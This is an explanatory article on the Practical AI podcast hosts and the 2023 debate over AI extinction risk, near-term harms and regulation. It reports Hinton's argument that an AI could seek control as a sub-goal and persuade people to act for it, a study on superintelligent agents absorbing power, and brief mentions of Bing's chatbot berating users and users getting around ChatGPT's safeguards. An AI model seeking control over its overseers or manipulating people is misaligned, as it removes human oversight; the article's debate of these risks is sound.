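# Chris Benson on the 2023 generative AI boom and the existential risk debate

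## The two hosts and the 2023 debate about AI risk

Chris Benson is a technologist at Lockheed Martin, the American arms and aerospace manufacturer, and co-hosts the weekly podcast *Practical AI* with the data scientist Daniel Whitenack. In 2023 they followed the boom in generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. That year, some of the field's most eminent researchers began to warn that AI might lead to human extinction. Others in the field answered that the warning was unfounded, or that it drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting.

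In this debate, existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as false output, discrimination or loss of privacy.

### A show for practitioners

Benson and Whitenack advertise Practical AI as a way to keep up with the field "while keeping one foot in the real world". A trailer for the show names two audiences, practitioners who want the latest tools and the "AI curious". Benson's profile page on Changelog, the site that carried the show, lists play counts of roughly 18,700 to 27,500 for episodes from mid-2022 to January 2023.

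Many episodes feature a guest. In the others, which the hosts call Fully Connected episodes, the two of them discuss the news on their own. These episodes are the best place to look for their opinions. The 2022 ones covered privacy, the geopolitics of AI and a lawsuit over a code-writing tool. In July of that year, some people were suggesting that large models might be close to sentience, and the summary of an episode from that month says the hosts "pour cold water on that notion". They were still using the format in 2026, when they discussed how to secure programs that carry out tasks on their own in Practical AI's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*.

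Benson came to Lockheed Martin from Honeywell, where he had built the company's first dedicated AI team. Southern Data Science's event notice for his talk, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Real World*, describes him as the engineering leader of Lockheed's AI Responsibilities team and a primary author of its AI ethics policies. In an article reported on by Edwards (2020), Benson and Matt Tarascio, then Lockheed's chief data and analytics officer, argued that AI did not yet meet legal and ethical standards well enough for some battlefield uses, so humans had to remain "a critical part of the decision cycle" there. Benson has since moved closer to weapons work. His Sessionize speaker profile, *Chris Benson*, gives his speciality as "massively scaled, fully autonomous, all-domain swarm warfare". His Changelog biography states that his opinions are his own.

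The ethics work left him wary of fine words. In August 2023, on Practical AI's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, he recalled being "deeply involved in the early details of AI ethics in several organizations". Good principles are hard to write, he said, and that is "still the easy part of the job", because the trouble starts when someone has to implement them. (Changelog's transcripts print no speaker names, but the job history in this passage fits Benson and not Whitenack.)

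In January, Whitenack introduced himself on Practical AI's *ChatGPT goes prime time!* (2023) as a data scientist with SIL International, a language nonprofit. According to a speaker page from AI Engineer, he applied machine learning to underserved languages there. By August he had moved to Prediction Guard, a company he founded, whose early product matched developers with suitable models and aimed for reliable output. Both men earned their living by getting AI into use, which may have influenced what they said about rules for it.

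### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and write. OpenAI refined the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and its scores are used to train the first. The hosts devoted their first recording of 2023 to ChatGPT and found it useful but unreliable. In March, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

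Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. It called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The risks it cited included propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation.

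The Future of Life Institute explained the limits of its request in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other research could continue, and people could keep using products already on the market. The institute answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation in a training run was a good proxy. By 31 March it counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, though it admitted that pranksters had added false names before the official release. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

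On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had spent decades working on neural networks, the loosely brain-like programs behind today's AI, and had joined the company in 2013 when it bought his start-up for $44 million. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought Google had behaved responsibly but wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. It also reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it.

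The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed with the extinction statement on 30 May. It is one sentence long and ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The list in Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. Those three companies were among the developers that a pause would have stopped. The statement did not call for a pause or any other particular measure, which probably made it easier to sign.

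### Hinton and Bengio on losing control

Hinton explained his reasoning at length in a late 2023 interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. Ten thousand copies of one digital neural network can each study different data, then share what they learn by copying the changes in their connection strengths. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way. Hinton concluded that such digital systems could become much more intelligent than we are.

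Hinton also argued that an effective AI system must be able to set itself sub-goals, as a traveller who wants to fly home must first get to an airport. Getting more control is a sub-goal that helps with almost every other. A capable system will notice this and may decide that its task would go better if humans stopped interfering. Cutting it off from machinery would not help, since it could talk people into acting for it. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI goals under which it never wants to take over.

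A sceptic can question the middle of this argument. A traveller who needs an airport does not usually try to own it, and Hinton does not show how much control a system would seek or quantify the danger.

SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reports that Hinton argued researchers should slow down until they understand the risks better. Within days, however, he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" because he expected China to carry on if the United States stopped. He preferred to continue development while putting "comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). His position is best read as regret that competition between nations will prevent a slowdown that might well be worth it.

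Bengio supported the slowdown, but at first mostly for reasons other than existential risk. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he defended the pause letter by pointing to disinformation, the concentration of power and what people with bad intentions could do with such tools. He denied that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk and said that harm to people alive today was "much more tangible".

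In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recounts that he had long thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After watching ChatGPT and GPT-4, he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and after reading more about safety he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He conceded that no mathematical model could settle the matter, but he saw that as a reason to act and cited a disagreement between physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%, thought it prudent to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and prepare.

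### Ng's arithmetic and Bender's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, replied to the extinction statement within about a week. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) said he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI would lead to extinction, and he promised to consult people who thought it might. By December he had done so and had not changed his mind. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he told senators that most of the arguments "boil down to 'it could happen'". He wrote that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth will not bring hostile aliens.

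Ng wanted people to name the steps to a catastrophe, estimate each one and multiply. His illustration covers the next hundred years. He gave less than 1 chance in 1,000 to a leading AI system adopting a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 to other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 to its gaining the means:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

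He called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and they are. Raising each factor tenfold changes the answer to 1 in 10,000. He also supported the first figure with the good behaviour of existing systems, whose output already reflects that people want them to obey the law. Hinton was talking about future systems far more intelligent than people, and the behaviour of a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence of how those would behave. Still, Ng's demand is fair, and neither Hinton's interview nor the extinction statement meets it.

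Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole subject. She co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models that the pause letter cited in support. She and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized the letter in a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They endorsed some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, a machine that seizes control is imaginary and not the source of the harm.

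In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said of the letter, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She told Fortune (2023) that she was upset with Hinton for not speaking out while he held power at Google, especially after the company ousted Gebru in 2020.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave the fullest version of this argument in early 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that language models cannot reason or understand their own output. Hinton, by contrast, believed that the systems understand much as people do.

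### Where they part

These people disagree on two questions. The first is how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Hinton and Bengio thought it likely enough to require serious effort immediately. Ng thought the chance was extremely small, and Bender thought the question was based on a misunderstanding of what the machines are.

The other question is whether attention to that danger takes attention away from present harm, and the sides divide a little differently on it. Ng agreed with Bender, telling the Senate that Congress and the White House have limited time and that talk of extinction may use it up. The Future of Life Institute answered that the two problems are "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for European AI legislation and for American action on misleading claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety also called for work on harms already under way. Alondra Nelson,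 who had left the Biden administration that February, cited a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported.

This second question is a factual one about how legislators spend their time, and the participants mostly asserted their answers. Hanna and Bender came closest to giving an example. They read the wording of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as hinting at theoretical catastrophe instead of real damage. But one example of vague wording does not show that a rule on discrimination or privacy failed because of it.

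The debate is still open. In the autumn of 2026 the Future of Life Institute was promoting *Control Inversion*, a study by Anthony Aguirre on why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers. Bender (2026) still rejected the terms of the discussion in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from June, and argued that "artificial intelligence" had been a marketing term since its first use in the 1950s.

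## ChatGPT and GPT-4 as useful but fallible tools

Before ChatGPT existed, Benson and Whitenack had already agreed with Bender that a language model can produce fluent text without meaning anything by it. In the summer of 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's dialogue system was sentient. Whitenack responded on Practical AI's *DALL-E is one giant leap for raccoons!* by reading aloud from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In that paper, Bender and her co-authors argue that people who meet fluent language assume a speaker who means something by it, but that a language model only strings words together according to how they combined in its training text. Benson said this matched his own reaction. He was not surprised that a sophisticated model could find the relationships within a language, but he called that "a far cry" from sentience.

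The episode was mainly about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for turning captions into detailed pictures. Whitenack, who began his career in physics, warned against treating complicated output as evidence of a mind. For example, a pendulum hung from the end of another starts in a simple position and soon moves in very complicated ways, but it is not sentient.

In 2022, Benson felt "almost farther away from the idea of sentience than ever". He still thought machines would probably become sentient, because "we are just biological systems", but only after a very long time. Whitenack said his own view depended on his faith.

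### Copilot and Galactica

The hosts recorded the Practical AI episode *Copilot lawsuits & Galactica "science"* a week before ChatGPT came out. Whitenack asked what event could set AI back as badly as the collapse of the exchange FTX had just set back cryptocurrency. Benson's worst case was an AI system causing a significant loss of life, which he specified as unintentional because of the industry he works in. Whitenack suggested the crash of a self-flying airliner. Benson thought such a crash would "create a lot of pause" without stopping AI, and he expected people to react more strongly to it than to the same number of deaths from another cause.

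They then turned to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. A class action filed on 3 November accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of reproducing open-source code without the credit its licences require. Benson used Copilot and liked it, but was "never quite comfortable with it". He doubted that people who had shared their code freely expected a large company to build on it this way. He said the dispute came down to who has responsibility and who has agency, and he did not know the answer.

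Galactica was a language model that Meta had trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. Whitenack read out a test by Janelle Shane, who had asked it to complete a sentence about how many giraffes had flown on a lunar mission. It gave the number 28, with 15 on the Moon and 13 on Mars, then changed the split to 17 and 11 in the next sentence. Benson liked the idea of the model but called its release a "misstep" by a company in a hurry, and predicted that nobody would trust it even if Meta fixed it. He also recalled that he and Whitenack had once criticized OpenAI for holding a model back, a decision that looked "a lot more reasonable in retrospect" after Galactica.

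### A partner for the children's story

When Benson and Whitenack discussed ChatGPT on Practical AI in January 2023, Whitenack's father and barber had both already asked him about it. Benson, who helps run an animal charity, had been using it to write a story to teach children about animals. The heroine was "a precocious raccoon named Pandora". He would write an opening, let ChatGPT continue it, and ask questions to steer the plot back when it went somewhere he did not want. He considered himself a decent writer but found the results far better than his own. His job had changed from creating the story to editing it, and he said using ChatGPT was "like having a partner in the process".

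Benson expected the charity to produce at least ten times as much material as before, but this was an enthusiastic user's estimate and he gave no measurements to support it. A children's story is also close to an ideal use for a chatbot, because a story about an invented raccoon doesn't need to be factually accurate and Benson was reading every line.

### How OpenAI trained it

Whitenack spent much of the episode on RLHF, a three-step training method that he thought explained why people liked ChatGPT's answers. He took most of his account from an article by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

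First, the developer trains an ordinary language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Whitenack said OpenAI's model had about 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He said OpenAI built ChatGPT from a version of GPT-3.5 that it had already refined on human conversations.

Next, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train the second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. OpenAI's reward model had about 6 billion parameters, roughly a thirtieth as many as the main model. Benson asked how human feedback could keep up with training at that scale. Whitenack answered that people need to rate only enough answers to train the reward model, which then does the scoring automatically. Nobody had settled how many ratings that takes or how large the reward model should be.

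In the last step, the developer makes a copy of the original language model and gives both the same prompt. The reward model scores the copy's answer, and the developer subtracts a penalty if that answer has strayed too far from the original's:

reward = preference score − λ × distance from the original model's output

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the copy could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusts the copy's parameters to raise the reward, keeping each adjustment small. After many rounds, the copy becomes the model the public uses.

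Whitenack hoped the ratings would reduce harmful and invented output, and they can when raters recognize it. But the ratings measure what people prefer, so a rater who does not know that a fact is out of date has no reason to mark the answer down.

### The Gebru error and Benson's reply

Benson passed on a friend's description of ChatGPT as a dozen world-class scientists who "never get it wrong". While he was talking, Whitenack asked ChatGPT which topics Practical AI should cover in 2023 and whom to invite. It sensibly suggested interpretability, safety and ethics, language and computer vision. Its suggested guests included Rachel Thomas, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru, but it listed Gebru as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and Whitenack pointed out that she no longer worked there.

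Benson replied that people "get things wrong constantly" yet hold these systems to a standard of perfection they cannot meet themselves. He would not assume that any one answer was completely right, and he thought the errors even gave the collaboration "a human element".

In February, on Practical AI's *Success (and failure) in prompting*, Benson said that when he searches the web for how to treat an injured animal, much of what he finds is wrong, and nobody is shocked. He said people were asking chatbots trick questions, such as the one about giraffes, to break them and write about it. He bet that they had never tried the same questions on an ordinary search engine, though he admitted he had not checked.

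This is partly right, because someone who wants a list of guests would otherwise ask a colleague or search the web, and both are sometimes wrong. Benson himself had just dated the story of Gebru's exit to "a few months ago", and Whitenack didn't correct him, though Google had ousted her in 2020.

Whitenack, however, asked for something an ordinary user might want, not a trick question, and got a false statement in the middle of a good answer. People searching the web can discount what Benson called "websites from quacks and nuts" because they can see which website they are on. ChatGPT's list had no sources, and Whitenack caught the error only because he knew the news. Benson had noticed the same difficulty with Galactica, which could produce an argument for the benefits of eating glass, with citations, in "exactly the right text that you'd expect from research papers".

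A popular model can also spread an error further than a person can, because it can repeat the same mistake about Gebru's job to everyone who asks. During an OpenAI outage, Whitenack had seen people joke about how many start-ups must be down because they had built everything on GPT-3. Errors in the model's answers would reach those start-ups' customers too. If a customer acted on a false answer, the blame could fall on OpenAI, the start-up or the customer. Benson had left the same question of blame open about Copilot.

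Benson's argument that humans are fallible too is stronger where someone can count the errors. In June, on Practical AI's *From ML to AI to Generative AI*, he applied it to flying. Benson, a pilot, said he already felt "very comfortable with modern AI models flying aircraft". A great human pilot might have 10,000 hours of experience, whereas a model could train on the equivalent of a million. At some point, he argued, the statistics would favour the machine so clearly that a rational person would choose it for a family flight. Whitenack credited him with the point about human fallibility and sensibly concluded that people should test both the automated system and the human operators, because the safer one may not be the one they expect. Training hours don't measure safety, but aviation also keeps safety records. In January neither host had an error rate for ChatGPT or for people answering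 the same questions, so knowing that both make mistakes was little help in deciding which to trust.

### Misbehaving chatbots

The February episode came out while Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which some users called Sydney, was drawing ridicule. Whitenack said it had told people they were bad users when they were factually correct. He did not think Bing was unusual. Users had quickly found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards, and image generators had exaggerated stereotypes or produced sexual pictures nobody had asked for.

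Benson thought the models were "reflecting ourselves very well". Developers had once worked with smaller collections of data that they could shape, but now they trained models on much of the internet, including its sarcasm and prejudice. He joked that everyone needed "global AI therapy". He also blamed competition, saying Google had panicked over Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology and then stumbled in the demonstration of its own chatbot, Bard. Companies can do more about the second problem, since they choose when to release a product. Benson still felt "a little bit bad" for them and would have told their executives to worry less about today's failures than about the long run.

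Whitenack said a model "has no clue what it's saying" and that developers could rely on it for creativity and coherence but not for facts or logic. His remedy was to control the prompt. Drawing on a lecture by Elvis Saravia, he said a good prompt contains an instruction, some context, the input and a cue for the output. To sort film reviews, for example, a developer tells the model to label each text neutral, negative or positive, pastes in the review and ends with the word "Sentiment". Benson compared this structure to guardrails. It does limit what can go wrong, but it would not have given ChatGPT the name of Gebru's employer.

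Two guests that spring had better answers to that problem. Beth Rudden, who runs a company that builds conversational AI, appeared in late March on Practical AI's *Explainable AI that is accessible for all humans*. Her system takes in a client's documents and records the page and paragraph behind each item, so it can show where an answer came from. A toy shop using it could tell a customer that it did not stock a certain toy, whereas ChatGPT, she said, would describe one that does not exist. In April Rajiv Shah, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned on Practical AI's *Capabilities of LLMs* that "these models lie". He advised businesses to find the facts with conventional search and use the language model only to put them into words. Both methods give the reader a source, which ChatGPT's list of guests lacked.

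### GPT-4 and its users

GPT-4 had been out for about a week when the hosts spoke to Rudden. She said people should not infer consciousness from what it wrote. Benson called that "a tall order" for anyone outside the field and said many people he talked to were struggling with it. Rudden suggested that people ask it about things they already know, or have it advertise blue tomatoes that grow on trees, which it would readily do.

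Whitenack was less worried about the public. His brother-in-law typed out a work speech as fast as he could and used ChatGPT only to tidy the language, which Whitenack thought was more responsible than the habits of some AI professionals. Benson took a similar approach with his 11-year-old daughter, starting her on a school assignment with ChatGPT but ending up having her do her own work.

GPT-4 impressed Benson mostly because it saved time. In June he described a friend who had spent part of a weekend getting it, as far as he remembered, to write code that builds PowerPoint presentations. A job that used to take a week now took minutes, and Benson thought the slides were better than most people could make. In the same conversation, Whitenack imagined a chatbot that answers questions from aircraft maintenance manuals. A technician asks how to fix a fault and gets the answer that the part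 is disposable and can come off. If the technician believes it, people could die, although nobody intended any harm. The same error rate can be tolerable in making slides, where a mistake embarrasses the author, and lethal in aircraft maintenance.

### Creativity and precision

In the January episode, Whitenack quoted a tweet by Chris Albon, then director of machine learning at Wikimedia. Albon wrote that science fiction had portrayed machines as logical and humans as creative, but generative AI was good at approximately correct output, and "if you need precision and accuracy, you need a human". Whitenack said the tweet had changed his thinking. Benson found it comforting because he had been wondering what role people would have left.

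It was a fair description of ChatGPT in January 2023, but it has not lasted as a general division of labour. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-checked proofs, and by 2026 AI systems were writing such proofs in research mathematics. A separate program checks that every step follows from the ones before, so it rejects an argument that is fluent but false.

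The checking program does the job that Albon had reserved for a human. Mathematics is well suited to this because its rules can be written out in full. A question such as where Timnit Gebru works has no proof to check, so the person asking still needs an up-to-date source.

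## Extinction warnings and government regulation

On 19 April 2023, three weeks after the pause letter, Practical AI published the hosts' conversation with Rajiv Shah of Hugging Face. Nobody in it mentioned the letter, Hinton or Bengio. Whitenack asked Shah how much of his time he spent on "ethical concerns, or hallucinations, or environmental concerns". Shah said a huge part, and talked about near-term harms, namely invented answers, training data of unknown origin and customers' fears that a model's output might contain copyrighted material.

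Benson asked about schools and said some people had told him they were "deathly afraid" of what chatbots would do to education and to the measurement of students' progress. He also described meeting a man in his mid-80s at a dinner who was trying to follow the news about AI. Benson told the man he would look back on this as the moment he became conscious of AI in his life, and that AI would "take off from this point forward". He did not say whether this growth should worry anyone.

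On 14 June, two weeks after the extinction statement, Practical AI released the episode *AI trends*, which Whitenack had recorded in San Francisco with the hosts of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. Benson did not take part. One of the Latent Space hosts said that a lot of content gets clicks from "fear of AI", whereas both podcasts focused on everyday use. Whitenack did not pursue the remark about fear. When the hosts asked him for the most interesting unsolved question in AI, he chose the poor performance of language models outside a few languages such as English and Mandarin.

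They also asked what had arrived sooner than he expected, and he said it was how general the models had become. During a workshop on fraud detection, he had put examples of insurance transactions into a prompt to see whether a language model could spot a fraudulent client, and he "got pretty far". The same generation of models had made Bengio worry about control. Whitenack advised listeners to try the new tools themselves.

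In July, according to the summary of Practical AI's *Cambrian explosion of generative models* (2023), the hosts speculated that open models, which anyone can download, would come to dominate, and ended with concerns about cybersecurity, productivity at work and human culture. Extinction is not among the listed concerns, but the summary is only a few lines long and may omit some topics. Later that month, Practical AI's *There's a new Llama in town* (2023) covered new models from Meta and Anthropic.

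Neither host took a position on the pause letter or the extinction statement in the April, June or August conversations, which doesn't show that they approved or rejected either. Benson came closest to mentioning the researchers behind the warnings in a joke on Practical AI on 9 August. After Whitenack suggested a business that would check whether AI products follow the rules, Benson named him the "godfather of AI compliance", since "godfather" was already a popular title for "at least three luminaries that we know". He was presumably thinking of Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and whom journalists often call the godfathers of AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the fear of extinction, so the joke doesn't show which of them Benson believed.

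### Lawmakers and open models

About half of the August conversation was about regulation, on which Benson said he was "kind of conflicted". He thought policymakers' work was important with so much changing, but that they were so far behind the people who build AI, including the show's listeners, that part of him wanted to "shoot spit wads at them". He gave them some credit for trying.

Whitenack brought up the European Union's draft AI Act. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others had just published an open letter asking the EU to ease some of the act's rules. They thought the draft treated open-source developers, who publish models and code that other people build into products, too much like companies selling a finished product. Whitenack also passed on a warning he had found through Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning: anyone who made a model available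 in the EU without extensive licensing and approvals could face massive fines. Developers living anywhere could be liable, because posting a model on Hugging Face makes it available in the EU.

Whitenack said that he and Benson loved open source. Playing devil's advocate, he added that if open-source AI was the reason new systems were spreading so quickly, it might also be creating the risky situations that lawmakers were trying to handle. He did not know how to regulate those situations without stifling open source.

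Benson thought the balance was hard to find because policymakers faced two fears at once. The public was afraid of AI, as he saw in the general press, while companies and other organizations feared that competitors or adversaries would get ahead of them. Policymakers also had to guess at tomorrow's technology from today's, and a law based on a bad guess could do damage. "It's a tough position to be in," he said. Hinton had concluded that the same kind of rivalry made a pause unrealistic. Benson did not say which fear should take priority.

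He was more definite about enforcement. AI was "moving so bloody fast", he said, that developers could easily get around a law by moving their models to a country with different rules. An American company that does most of its business in America has to obey American regulators, but many small businesses are not tied to one place. Earlier in the episode he had raised the same doubt about private licences. OpenAI's terms appeared to forbid people from training rival models on GPT-4's output, yet developers were openly doing so and posting the results. Benson said that a model's origin becomes very hard to trace after a few rounds of copying, and that he had "no idea" how anyone would enforce the terms.

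The hosts' two worries are in tension. If moving a model abroad avoids the law, a hobbyist outside Europe has little to fear from it. But moving abroad does not help if the law covers every model that Europeans can download. In practice, enforcement depends on whether the developer has something to lose in Europe. A company with European customers can't easily avoid the law, while a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a lone programmer on another continent.

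The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly addressed the open-source complaint by exempting developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026).

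### Principles and audits

Before they recorded the August episode, Benson sent Whitenack the AI Bill of Rights, the White House's non-binding blueprint of October 2022. He considered it "kind of late to the game" and called it "very nice, lovely, fluffy language". Having done ethics work himself, he expected it to be hard to apply. At each point, he wondered which of many possible meanings a developer should choose and how to implement it.

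Whitenack went through two of the principles. Under the first, people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems, and developers should consult the public, test for risks and keep monitoring. He would have to do much of this anyway to satisfy SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to check how a company protects its customers' data. The second principle covers discrimination by algorithms, and he said some of it was "a nice principle, but what do I do with it?"

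Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. It could treat two groups equally by approving the same share of applicants from each, or by giving creditworthy applicants in both groups the same chance of approval. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and the bank cannot tell from the principle alone which to use. This supports Benson's point about interpretation, though a principle can be useful before the details are settled, since it at least obliges the bank to look for a disparity. Benson's one specific objection was to the human fallback, which he thought would become impractical as machines took on work too fast for people.

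Whitenack expected companies to impose AI rules on each other through contracts, whether or not lawmakers acted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a U.S. government agency, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. He imagined an insurer buying AI from a supplier. Because the insurer takes on some liability for the AI's decisions, it asks the supplier to prove that it follows the framework, perhaps through an outside audit like those companies already use for health privacy law. Whitenack had been through audits himself and had limited expectations of them, since a company asked whether it has a policy can produce one that its employees may never read.

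Benson saw a "huge business opportunity", but new models were appearing so quickly that he thought companies would need other AI models to check them. He joked that it was "meta turtles all the way down". A model that checks other models can also make mistakes, so somebody has to check it too.

Whitenack's forecast has held up well. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and outside auditors now certify companies against it. But audits are better suited to near-term harm than to Hinton's worry. An auditor can compare a bank's decisions across groups of applicants, but nobody has a comparable test to show that a much more capable system would never try to take control.

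### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and that week countries attending a British summit at Bletchley Park agreed on a declaration. Benson and Whitenack went through both in Practical AI's *Government regulation of AI has arrived* (2023), an episode released on 7 November.

The order covered practical duties and catastrophic risk together. It called for guidelines on watermarking AI-generated content and for standards against "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cybersecurity risks", as GZERO Media's *Everybody wants to regulate AI* reported. It also used the Defense Production Act, a law with wartime origins, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their safety tests. It did not limit what they could build. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable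 models could cause catastrophic harm, but it bound nobody. GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* describes it as a 28-country statement of intent. (The podcast's summary counts 29 signatories, which is right if the EU is included.)

The summary emphasizes the order, so Benson and Whitenack probably spent more time on what agencies and companies had to do than on the declaration's warnings. But the order also had provisions on catastrophic risk, so the emphasis doesn't show how much they said about that risk.

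The summary also says that the order "has the force of law". That was true of its instructions to federal agencies, but a president cannot pass new laws and a successor can cancel an order. After the election of November 2024, Benson and Whitenack spent about seven minutes of a Practical AI episode on what the result would mean for AI, and another two on open and closed models under Donald Trump. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

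### Benson and Ben Buchanan in 2026

Benson returned to regulation in Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power* (9 March 2026). Hosting without Whitenack, he interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI. Buchanan explained the government's limited knowledge of AI, which Benson had criticised earlier. He said the American government had its own knowledge of nuclear technology, satellites and jet aircraft because it paid for much of the early work on them, whereas private companies developed modern AI. His job was largely to explain AI to officials. He said his graduate students "definitely know more than congress does".

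Buchanan also had a partial answer to Benson's worry about borders. Anyone can send a finished model abroad, but training a powerful one takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Buchanan said that about 97% of those chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Chips are physical, so a government can stop them at a border, and the Biden administration restricted their sale to China from 2022. Buchanan argued that the restrictions were working. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had acknowledged in a December 2025 paper that a lack of computing power was holding it back.

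Buchanan wanted a large lead over China partly for safety. If two countries believe they are in an arms race, each has a reason to cut corners, whereas a country that is far ahead can afford to slow down and test its systems. This gets around Hinton's objection to a pause, but only if the lead is long and the government is willing to use it. The lead now looks short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model available for download, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Benson had raised the surge of Chinese open models with Buchanan and said people often asked him whether the models were safe to use. Chip controls can slow the training of such models, but they cannot stop people from copying one that has already been released.

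Benson also asked how to weigh speed against caution. He mentioned transport, the military and the effect of AI in social media on young people, as his daughter was about to start high school. He said the Trump administration had seemed to "go both directions on that at different times", which he found confusing.

Buchanan replied by comparing AI to the early American railways, although he had told Benson earlier that he tried to avoid analogies. Trains often had no air brakes, the couplings between cars were poor, tracks came in different widths, and thousands of people died. Over several decades, companies and the government fixed these faults, and trains became faster as well as safer. He concluded that "we get AI opportunity through AI safety".

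The comparison works for harms that people can survive and learn from. Railway engineers improved brakes after trains crashed, and a regulator can tighten the rules for chatbots after one gives dangerous advice. Nobody would be left to improve the rules after human extinction, so anyone who takes Hinton's warning seriously needs precautions that work the first time.

American policy has continued to move both toward and away from regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws (CSIS, *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws*). On 2 June 2026, his administration issued another order, which Paul, Weiss' *The White House's Executive Order on AI Model Testing Explained* describes as an order on AI model testing. Anthropic's Mythos model helped prompt it, according to CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*.

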